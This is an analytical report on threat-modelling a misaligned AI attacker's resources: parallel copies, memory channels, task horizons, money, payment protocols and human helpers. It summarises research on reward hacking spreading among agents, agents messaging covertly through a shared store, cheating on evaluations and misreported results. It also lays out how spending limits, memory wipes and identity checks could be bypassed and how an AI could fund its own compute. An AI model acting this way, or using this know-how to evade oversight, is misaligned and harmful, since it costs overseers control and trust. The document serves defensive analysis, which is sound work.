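Even a correct count of worker-equivalents can mislead, because some work doesn't go faster with more workers. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N instances, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If a tenth of the job is sequential, 200 instances finish it 9.6 times as fast as one, and no number of instances can finish it more than ten times as fast.

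Speed and numbers are not interchangeable, because faster instances also shorten the sequential part of a job. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. Under the worker-equivalents formula, these equal 50 million copies at human speed. But the million fast copies would finish the job with the sequential tenth about 50 times sooner than the 50 million slow ones.

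An attacker can easily split some work among many copies of an AI, such as looking for flaws in a thousand programs or sending a fraudulent message to a thousand companies. Getting deep into one well-defended network is harder to split up, because each step depends on what the last one revealed, and some steps involve waiting for an employee to log in or answer a message. Extra copies therefore tend to increase the number of targets more than they speed up an attack on any one of them. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, AI research has the same problem, and limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even if automation produced millions of virtual researchers.

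Coordinating instances also takes computing power. Two hundred instances form 19,900 pairs, so they can't all confer with one another and need some kind of hierarchy or shared record. If every instance has to read a record of the others' work, its input grows, and the same rack can run fewer instances. In the table above, increasing the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens reduces the workforce by more than 97%. The loss can be much larger than an analyst would guess from experience with human teams. A shared record is also evidence that defenders could find.

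### Shared blind spots

Ten copies of a model are less useful than ten people with different training if the copies all fail at the same things. Suppose a model's attempts to break into ten targets succeed 20% of the time on average. If it has a 20% chance at each target and every attempt is independent, ten attempts on each give it a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance per target, and it will probably get into about nine of them. But if it always gets into two targets and never into the other eight, because they require an idea it never generates, even a hundred attempts on each will get it into only those two. A published success rate of 20% fits both cases, so an analyst needs the results of repeated attempts at each target to tell them apart.

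Copies can work around some of this. A user can give them different instructions or information, and their outputs vary somewhat by chance. An attacker with access to several models could also mix them. Still, an analyst should be slow to assume that a thousand copies will find something the first fifty missed.

### Whether the copies would pursue one aim

A worker-equivalent count also assumes that all the workers follow the same plan. Separate instances could acquire a common plan through a shared channel, and recent experiments measured how easily misbehaviour spreads through such a channel.

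*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

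When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been "accepted". 94% of agents cheated when their file contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Vaid traced the first cheats to one sentence in the team's instructions, rather than to the team itself. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the opening round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

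Models differed widely, so an analyst can't assume that a result for one model's copies holds for another's. With one accepted cheat in the file, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% when there was none. The rate for gpt-5.6-terra rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view.

Cheats spread even when an AI reviewer caught them. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after finding a cheat in the file, nearly always one labelled as rejected. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that the file supplies a method that works. The second explanation fits the rejected cheats better, since a rejected entry still shows the next agent how to pass the test. If that explanation is right, defenders should remove the entry from the file instead of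 only marking it as forbidden.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could read the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, with no cheat to copy. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started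 with an empty file. Whether agents keep cheating seems to depend largely on what is still in their context.

These experiments involved one kind of misbehaviour, in programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The agents had no joint project, and each copied a trick that helped with its own task. Such a trick spreads much more easily than a plan that requires some instances to take risks for others. The results are good evidence that one misbehaving instance can lead others to do the same through an ordinary shared file, but weak evidence that the copies would then act together.

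Evidence from outside such experiments is mixed. In one of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says it is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread, because an agent would probably not have found the shared message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. There was no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. In a Google DeepMind study that tbreak describes, a swarm of agents working on proofs reacted in different ways after one found how to fool the automatic grader. Some used the exploit, some eventually accepted it, and some never noticed it. About 24% audited the fake proofs, warned their peers or filed complaints, but they couldn't stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement.

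A conspiracy among AI copies would not last long if a quarter of them reported it to their human overseers and the overseers paid attention. Vaid's results suggest that honest instances can also influence other instances directly. A warning in the team's chat cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 cases to 18, though most agents still cheated after a warning once the file had marked the cheat as accepted. When an honest agent instead put an abort note above its own code in the file, the note had almost no effect.

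Google DeepMind's control roadmap therefore makes a cautious assumption when it treats untrusted agents as one coordinated adversary. This is sensible for deciding what defences to build, because a serious fault in the weights could give every copy the same aim from the start, without persuasion. But it will usually overestimate how much labour an AI attacker has. A better estimate starts with the instances that can communicate, and counts the others only if the plan works without coordination. Scales made for human attackers often use headcounts and have no obvious place for this distinction.

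## Memory and long-running operation

Instances that run one after another, like copies that run side by side, can share a plan only through some channel. A language model keeps nothing between calls except the text that the harness saves and sends again, so a plan of many steps needs persistent storage. To fill in the memory entry of a resource profile, an analyst has to identify that storage and who else can read or change it.

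### Ways to carry information forward

The simplest way for the model to remember earlier steps is to keep them in its context, which is the text it receives in one call. The context grows with every step, so at step 80 the model can still use information from step 3. Every model has a maximum context length. When a run approaches it, the harness can have the model write a summary to replace the earlier text. The run can then continue, but without whatever the summary left out.

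The harness can carry information from one run to the next by saving notes in a memory file and loading them into the next prompt, or by giving the agent a database to search. Saved notes don't restart the agent, so ongoing work also needs an automatic trigger, such as a timer or a rule that starts the harness when an email arrives. Always-on personal agents such as OpenClaw combine stored notes with these triggers. Agents that work together can also share information through a repository, which is a collection of files with a history of changes, or by sending each other notes.

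| Form | What lasts, and for how long | Who can usually read it | Who can usually edit or erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The full text of one run, until the run ends | Whoever operates the harness; the model's provider, if it keeps logs | The harness; the agent normally only adds to it |
| Summary | A shortened account, until the next summary | The same people | The agent writes it; the original survives only in logs |
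| Memory file or database | Notes and facts, until someone deletes them | The agent and the owner of the storage | Usually both |
| Scheduled wake-up | An instruction to start the agent later | Administrators of the machine or service | Administrators; the agent too, if it can schedule jobs |
| Shared repository | Files and their earlier versions | Everyone with access, including other agents | Anyone with write access, though old versions usually remain |
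| Note to another instance | A message, for as long as the channel keeps it | The recipient, and the channel's owner if they know to look | The channel's owner, and often the sender |

These arrangements are typical, but the analyst should check each one. An agent that can edit its memory file can delete what it wrote last week, unless the storage keeps old versions. Outsiders may also be able to write to the file indirectly. If an agent saves text from a web page, every later prompt that includes the saved text contains words written by the page's author.

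### The arithmetic of long plans

Suppose each step of a plan fails with probability f, the agent notices and repairs a share r of its failures, and the steps are independent. The chance that all n steps come out right is

(1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ.

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time and repairs no failures completes a 50-step task 61% of the time and a 200-step task 13% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine in ten failures, it completes the 200-step task 82% of the time. The ability to repair mistakes can therefore matter more than making each step more reliable when steps already rarely fail.

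Agents have been weak at long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the difficulties of leading systems.

Repair depends on memory, because an agent can't tell that a file is wrong without some record of what should be in it. If poor summaries reduce the share of failures that are repaired from 90% to 50%, the 200-step plan succeeds only 37% of the time. An attacker also can't repair a mistake that has already raised the alarm. If half of all failures raise the alarm and end the run, the plan succeeds at most 37% of the time.

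The formula is only a rough guide. Real steps are not independent, so a wrong belief at step 5 can spoil the next fifty. A plan with several routes to the same goal can also succeed even if one step fails, whereas the formula counts any failed step as failure of the whole plan.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the best-known measure of sustained work. METR hires professionals, who average about five years' experience, and times them on most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time humans take. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

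A 40-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unsupervised. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works five times as fast would finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in eight hours.

During 2026 METR's tasks became too easy to measure the newest models reliably. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks but acknowledged that relatively few of them were too hard for the newest models. That month Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that by early March METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the forecast looked much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour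 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating then made the measurements even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. According to a July 2026 eWeek article, the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. An attacker has no reason to respect the rules of a task, so the lower figure may understate what a misaligned model could achieve. But finding the expected answer to a long task is very different from doing the work, and most break-ins have no such answer to find.

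METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Agents did worse where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

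The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a measured 40-hour horizon could be 17 or 92 hours. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

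Horizons look much shorter in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI figures from November showing that agents working without help finished only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. Agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. In the same month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

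Naam (2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) calculates that extrapolations of METR's trend give time horizons at 80% reliability that are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The extrapolations are inferred from a general index of capabilities, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. The rest is unsurprising, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a researcher's tasks depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code.

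The attacker in a computer network intrusion can usually check whether a password works, as in METR's tasks, but also has to learn an unfamiliar system and avoid an opponent. A threat model should therefore not assume that an agent with a week-long time horizon can sustain a week-long intrusion.

The reliability an attacker needs also matters. A 50% success rate may be enough for one that can try many targets, but not for one that needs to remain undetected for weeks. If failures arrived at a constant rate, as in the formula above, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Its data also depart from a constant failure rate. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5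 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Agents that run for weeks

AI Village is a public experiment in which agents share a group chat and each have their own computer. AI Digest, a project that tracks AI capabilities, started it with four agents running for two hours a day. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes it at a later stage, with 27 agents running for eight hours a day on goals that last one to three weeks, such as setting up merchandise stores or reducing global poverty.

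Each session starts with a prompt that contains the goal, recent chat and the agent's memory file. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file, and condenses it when it grows too long. Kozobarich saw two kinds of failure. Sometimes a fact was missing and the agent repeated work. More seriously, notes such as "I verified before reporting" left out the doubts attached to the original work. Within a session, agents often caught such mistakes by checking their action logs. But after several summaries only the conclusion was left, and later agents built on it.

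The agents also wrote handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons, but mostly didn't consult them, even after they gained a tool to search the Village's history. A memory entry that records only "has a notes folder" may therefore overstate what the agent can do with it. However, AI Village is closer to fieldwork than to a controlled experiment, and its agents run on models of very different ages, so their failures are weak evidence about the best current models.

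Coding agents built around a single session have had similar trouble. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes how they declare a task complete when it isn't, or bring back a bug they fixed nine turns earlier. Osmani contrasts them with agents that can work for days or weeks across many contexts and leave structured files from which a later session can resume.

More notes can even make an agent perform worse. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. This suggests that defenders could disrupt a long-running attack by changing passwords and moving sensitive files. An intruder's old notes may then mislead it, although an agent that checks its notes would only lose time.

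Over about three months in 2026, agents inside OpenAI used a shared software store to leave each other messages, and people mostly didn't notice, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *How three OpenAI agent collectives formed and fell over three months* (2026). One group left more than 70,000 messages. The agents had not been given a shared memory, but they made one from a tool that OpenAI had provided for another purpose.

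### Whether harm in many steps needs persistent memory

An agent without persistent memory might still be able to carry out a harmful plan that takes several steps. A security team might reason that it can't, because later steps need the results of earlier ones and a model keeps nothing between runs. This reasoning could be wrong in three ways.

An AI may be able to carry out a plan within one session, using its context as memory. A hundred steps that each add 1,000 tokens come to 100,000 tokens, no more than some ordinary coding sessions use. As agents get faster and contexts get longer, more plans fit into one session. A task that would take a person a week might need no stored memory, so limiting the length of a run can matter as much as banning memory files.

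Fresh instances may also arrive at the same plan independently, since copies of one model tend to share its faults. In Vaid's experiments, about a third of the agents that started with an empty file cheated anyway. If a plan needs all ten instances in ten sessions to act, and each has a 90% chance of reaching the same plan, it succeeds 35% of the time. With a 50% chance per instance, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. But some harm accumulates even if only some instances act. If five of the ten each let one flaw into a company's code, the company still has five flaws. Instances can't reconstruct a plan when a step depends on something they can't work out afresh, such as a random password or which employee has already answered a message.

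Finally, progress on a plan can persist in the changes an agent makes to its environment, so a later instance can continue without knowing the earlier steps. If one instance widens the agent's permissions on Monday, Tuesday's instance starts with the wider permissions without needing to be told. A planted flaw or an extra scheduled job would also still be there. Wiping the agent's memory file overnight would undo none of these changes.

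An AI doesn't need persistent memory in the ordinary sense to cause harm over many steps. It needs some lasting state, but that state can be in its context, in a situation that recurs or in the world. Removing memory files still helps against plans that run for weeks, depend on secrets and have to adapt to defenders, and the most ambitious plans are probably of this kind. It helps little against plans that are fast or whose damage accumulates.

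The profile should therefore list every place where one instance can write and a later one can read, whatever its purpose. Engineers can search for such places by giving one instance a random word and asking it to get the word to a later instance without using the official memory. If the later instance produces the word, they have found a channel, but a failed test doesn't rule one out because a more capable model might succeed.

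### Stored memory as evidence

Defenders can also inspect an agent's memory. An agent that uses notes to carry a plan across many sessions has to write at least part of the plan in a form its later instances can use, and people can often read it too. Defenders can search the notes for references to monitoring, correct a false entry, or delete the file and see whether the behaviour continues. If each instance works out the plan again without notes, defenders have no such file to inspect, although the logs of each run may still reveal the plan.

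The record helps defenders only if somebody reads it, and OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages that attracted little attention. A misaligned agent could also phrase its notes innocently or erase them. Even an honest agent's memory can be a poor account of what happened. *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a largely automated site, describes an AI Village agent whose logs contradicted its report of its results. Investigators should therefore compare the notes with an action log that the agent can't edit.

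A company may be safer if it gives agents an official memory and monitors it than if it forbids memory and leaves them to improvise their own. The agent should be able to correct outdated notes, which could otherwise mislead it. The storage can keep every earlier version where the agent has no permission to delete it, so that corrections don't destroy evidence.

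## Money and payment systems

A plan that runs for weeks needs somebody to pay for the computing power. While an agent works for the company that deployed it, the company pays. The agent needs its own money once it runs somewhere else or its plan requires something it hasn't been given. Money can buy computing power, accounts with online services, data, and human labour for tasks that software can't do, such as receiving a parcel. Even a small sum can therefore change several other entries in the resource profile. Some agents manage without money, though. In the incident from METR's assessment, Claude Opus 4.6 found that its account had run out of credit and used a free model instead.

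### Ways to start with money

The simplest case is a company card, where the bank enforces the limit and the company can cancel the card by phone. An agent may also have authority to buy things without holding a card, for example through a shop account where the user has saved one. The only limits are then those the shop or card issuer enforces, which is how OpenAI's Operator could buy eggs without being asked to.

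A cryptocurrency wallet is a secret key that lets whoever holds it spend the balance. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how developers fund an agent's wallet with stablecoins, usually USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. The agent then spends them without a person approving each purchase. About 90% of the active wallets in the data received another deposit within 30 days, so the balance is not a firm limit on spending. If a developer's software tops up the wallet automatically, an agent that starts with $50 can spend far more.

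An advertising budget can buy only people's attention, and a cloud budget can buy only computing power, though computing power may be all that an AI actor wants.

Credentials that can run up charges are the easiest form of money to overlook, because no account shows a balance. Suppose an agent has a key to a cloud service that bills monthly, and a server with eight GPUs (the chips that run AI models) costs $16 an hour. If the agent starts 100 servers on Friday evening and no quota stops it, the company owes about $96,000 after 60 hours. The profile should give the balance, any automatic top-up, and the total the agent could charge before something outside it blocked further spending.

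### How payment systems authorise a purchase

Google launched its system, AP2, with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out these steps for a purchase when the user is present:

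1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed copy of it.
2. The agent drafts one mandate for the basket and one for the payment, and sends both to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary program code controls, with no language model involved.
3. The user reads the details on that screen and signs.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details, which checks it and returns a payment credential.
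5. The merchant compares the basket mandate with its own copy and has its payment processor take the money.

A user who will be away signs a set of constraints, called an open mandate, in advance. The mandate contains the agent's public key so that no other agent can use the mandate. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task. The agent itself later signs the exact purchase, and the merchant and the holder of the payment details check the purchase against the constraints.

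AP2 is useful for threat modelling because it treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking. But it relies on the agent to follow one important rule. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another unless it has received a rejection, so that one approval can't cover several purchases. A misaligned agent has no reason to obey this rule, so an analyst should find out whether anyone else counts the purchases.

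OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses one-time tokens. The agent opens a checkout session with the merchant, adds the items and chooses a delivery option. Under the protocol's *Delegate payment*, the card details are then sent with an "allowance" that specifies a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. The reply contains a token that can only pay for that purchase.

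In Stripe's version, described in *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the "agent" sets a token's maximum to match the price and can revoke the token at any time. "Agent" here means whoever holds the Stripe account where the card is stored, normally the business that runs the AI. The cap protects the buyer from a dishonest seller or a thief who steals the token. It gives little protection from a misaligned AI that can request another token, so the business or the card issuer has to impose any limit on total spending.

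Coinbase's x402 builds the payment into an ordinary web request. A program asks for a paid resource, and the server replies with a price and a wallet address. The program repeats its request with a signed authorisation that specifies both wallets, the amount and how long it is valid (65 seconds in the specification's example). A service called a facilitator checks the signature and the balance, then records the transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Cloudflare points out that the payer needs a wallet but no account. The specification leaves budgets to whoever writes the wallet software.

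The card networks are extending their existing systems to payments by AI agents. When someone pays by card, the merchant's bank sends the charge through the network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it. Visa's Intelligent Commerce scheme and the Trusted Agent Protocol build on this system for authorisation and fraud control, according to the company's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. Visa also contributed to the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and the payments company Tempo. According to Dune, an agent using this protocol authorises a spending limit once and then makes many small payments under it.

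| System | Whom it identifies | Limit it enforces | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user, or a company vouching for the agent; the agent's key | The user's constraints and an expiry time | No revocation step; the mandate expires, or the issuer blocks the card |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The card and the merchant | Amount, merchant, session and expiry, for each token | With Stripe's tokens, the business that issued the token |
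| x402 | A wallet address | The exact price and the wallet's balance | Anyone else with the key can empty the wallet |
| Cards | The cardholder | The issuer's limit | The cardholder or the issuer |

An agent that can use several payment systems can choose the one with the weakest limit. For example, a $100 cap on its card does not stop it from spending $5,000 from a wallet it also controls.

### How much agents spend

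Grigera Naón reports figures from the analytics company Chainalysis that suggest rapid growth in x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase started. The running total rose from about 1,500 payments in mid-2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes.

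The number of payments is a poor measure of use, because the facilitator pays the transaction fees and a seller can pay itself millions of times for almost nothing. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to June 2026, looking for money that returned to its senders. About 21% of the payments went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. They could confirm only $187,861 in payments to named services. Independent spending could be as high as $20.3 million, because they couldn't identify most recipients.

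Even independent spending may come from a simple script rather than an AI, since both leave the same record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains, removed suspicious flows, and attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million to agents. He estimates that agents spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. His tests may miss many real agents, because they classify a wallet that always pays the same price as a script, and an agent with one narrow job would also pay the same price each time.

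These figures cover only one system, which handles tiny purchases. They exclude, for example, a flight that an agent books with its user's saved card. They are better evidence of how much an AI could earn by selling services to other agents, which is very little so far. That could change quickly, since the foundation that now runs x402 started work in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google (Linux Foundation, 2026).

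### What agents did with money

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and that the email tool couldn't send real emails.

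The shop lost money at first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a small fraction of their value. In a second phase, with newer models and more sites, the business became profitable. Anthropic had given Claudius a way to collect payment before it ordered goods, and had put a second agent in charge of it as chief executive, with targets to enforce. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Because Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the management at about the same time, the result doesn't show which change helped most. An agent that had to support itself would also need enough profit to pay for its own computing power.

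Simulations remove the human help and allow repeated runs. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs one simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over long runs. The paper acknowledges that the ability to acquire capital has both ordinary and dangerous uses. In the harder *AutoVend* (2026), an agent manages 20 machines at sites such as factories and campuses, with a shared warehouse and a charge for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a fixed set of rules for managing stock. This is a poor result for late 2026, but it is less reassuring for defenders because an agent can write such rules into a program and follow them.

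The best-known AI with a fortune is Truth Terminal, a language model that attracted a following by posting on social media. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000, and an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency token and sent some to its wallet. The model promoted the token, and the price rose until the wallet was worth millions of dollars on paper. A second AI probably couldn't rely on getting money this way, because people supplied the initial money and the token, and much of the appeal was the novelty of an AI asking for money. The case still shows that an AI can obtain money without working or stealing if enough people find it entertaining.

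### How long $1,000 lasts

Suppose an AI system has M dollars, pays c dollars an hour for computing power and earns y dollars an hour. If c is greater than y, its money lasts

M / (c − y) hours.

An AI system with $1,000 and no income can rent an eight-GPU server at $16 an hour for 62.5 hours, or 2.6 days. Earning $10 an hour would extend this to about a week. To keep the server indefinitely, the system would have to earn $384 a day.

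A price of $16 an hour works out to $2 per GPU per hour. Rental prices vary considerably between providers and chips, and doubling the price would halve the rental time a given sum buys. An AI system could pay a provider per token instead of renting a server. The table applies Epoch AI's token prices for Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 to one instance that writes 50 tokens a second continuously.

| What the AI pays for | Cost per day | How long $1,000 lasts | Income needed per 30 days |
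|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU server at $16 an hour | $384 | 2.6 days | $11,520 |
| Eight-GPU server at $32 an hour | $768 | 1.3 days | $23,040 |
| One instance of Claude Opus 4.7 | $259 | 3.9 days | $7,776 |
| One instance of Kimi K2.6 | $52 | 19 days | $1,555 |

A busy server is cheaper per instance. If it produces 1,000 tokens a second, it can run 20 instances at about $19 a day each. But the AI needs a copy of the model's weights, and the model has to fit in the server's memory. An AI that buys tokens doesn't need the weights, but it depends on a provider that can cancel its account. An AI with little money would probably do best to start with one cheap instance and rent a server only once it had an income.

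An AI would struggle to earn the $11,520 a month for one server by selling to other agents. Hodge estimates that all agents together spend less than that each month on x402. His most generous test, 7.5% of the screened payments, would raise the estimate to about $120,000 a month, enough for ten servers if a single AI captured the entire market. Ling and colleagues found that the typical seller in Coinbase's catalogue that received any payment had earned $3.96 in total.

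METR's 2024 analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, considered AI agents that copy themselves, pay for their own computing power and avoid shutdown. As a source of income, it looked at business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. METR estimated that agents with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $16 an hour per server, $100 million pays for about 700 servers for a year. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, but it assumed the 5% share and didn't show that agents could take it from experienced criminals or keep it once banks and police responded.

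Someone who steals money by fraud also has to move it. A bank can freeze a suspicious transfer, so criminals recruit people to pass the money through their own accounts, or set up companies to disguise it. Cryptocurrency is easier to move. After North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, they laundered $160 million of it within 48 hours. But they were an experienced, state-backed team, and investigators can still trace transfers on a public ledger.

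An AI that can steal a cloud credential may not need money or a bank account. How much cloud computing it can use then depends on how long the theft goes unnoticed.

### Whether identity checks are a real limit

Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and large cloud providers try to establish who their customers are, a process known as "know your customer". In the United States, a bank must verify the identity of any person who opens an account, and the legal definition of a person doesn't include an AI system. An AI therefore needs a human, a company or a false identity to open an ordinary bank account. In the 2025 RepliBench tests of whether agents could replicate themselves, many agents could operate cloud providers' interfaces but struggled to pass identity checks. Newer models can presumably forge better documents.

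No identity check applies to a wallet that an AI creates for itself. The AI can receive stablecoins in it and spend them directly on computing power from providers that accept them. But these providers are small. One that accepted x402 payments advertised only hundreds of high-end GPUs, which is plenty for an AI starting with $1,000 but far too few for one that wants to run on the scale of a large company. Identity checks therefore limit how large an independent AI can grow more than whether it can start.

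METR argued in 2024 that shell companies would probably get an AI past basic checks, and that it could also buy gaming GPUs from ordinary shops. Both routes would probably involve people, if only to sign papers or plug in the machines. Some evidence about this comes from North Korean operatives, who got remote jobs at more than 320 companies with the help of AI tools but needed accomplices in the United States to host the laptops that made them look like local employees. The employers' checks failed against a group that had both AI and human helpers, but they might have held against an AI working alone.

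A check slows an AI down even if the AI eventually passes it. If verification takes three working days, an AI paying for a $16-an-hour server with its last $1,000 runs out of money first, while one that spends $52 a day can wait. Delays are therefore most effective when combined with low spending limits.

The greatest weakness of identity checks is that many agents never face them. An agent with a company card or a cloud login uses an identity that somebody else has already verified. The bank knows the company, but has no obvious way to tell whether an employee or a misaligned agent chose the purchase. AP2's signed mandates help if the merchant requires them. Payment monitoring is also badly suited to agents. Hodge explains that their payments are too small to trigger most value-based alarms and too numerous for count-based alarms to be useful.

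A threat model should therefore count an identity check as a barrier only when the AI needs a new account. If the AI starts with a working card or cloud login, the barriers are the spending limit and the person who reviews the bill.

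## Contact with people

Conversation is a resource for an AI agent because the people it talks to may help it by doing things it can't. For example, the person who reviews an agent's bill can often raise its spending limit too, and an agent that can message that person can ask for an increase. The number of people an agent can message is a poor measure of its chance of getting help, so the contact entry in the resource profile should also record what those people can provide.

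### What people can supply

| Kind of help | Example | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical action | Plugging in a server, posting a parcel | Almost anyone in the right place |
| Identity and signatures | Opening a bank account, signing a lease | An adult with the right papers |
| Credentials | Reading out a login code | The account holder |
| Money | Topping up a wallet | Anyone with some to spare |
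| Information | Saying who is on duty on Sunday night | Staff, who may not know that it matters |
| Wider permissions | Unblocking a website, switching off approval prompts | An administrator, or the user if the setting is theirs |
| Advocacy | Arguing that the company should keep a model running | Anyone, though a manager's word counts for more |

Some of this help lasts much longer than the conversation. A person who hands over a password may give the agent months of access, whereas the agent has to ask again each time it needs a parcel posted. People also can't take back information they have given it.

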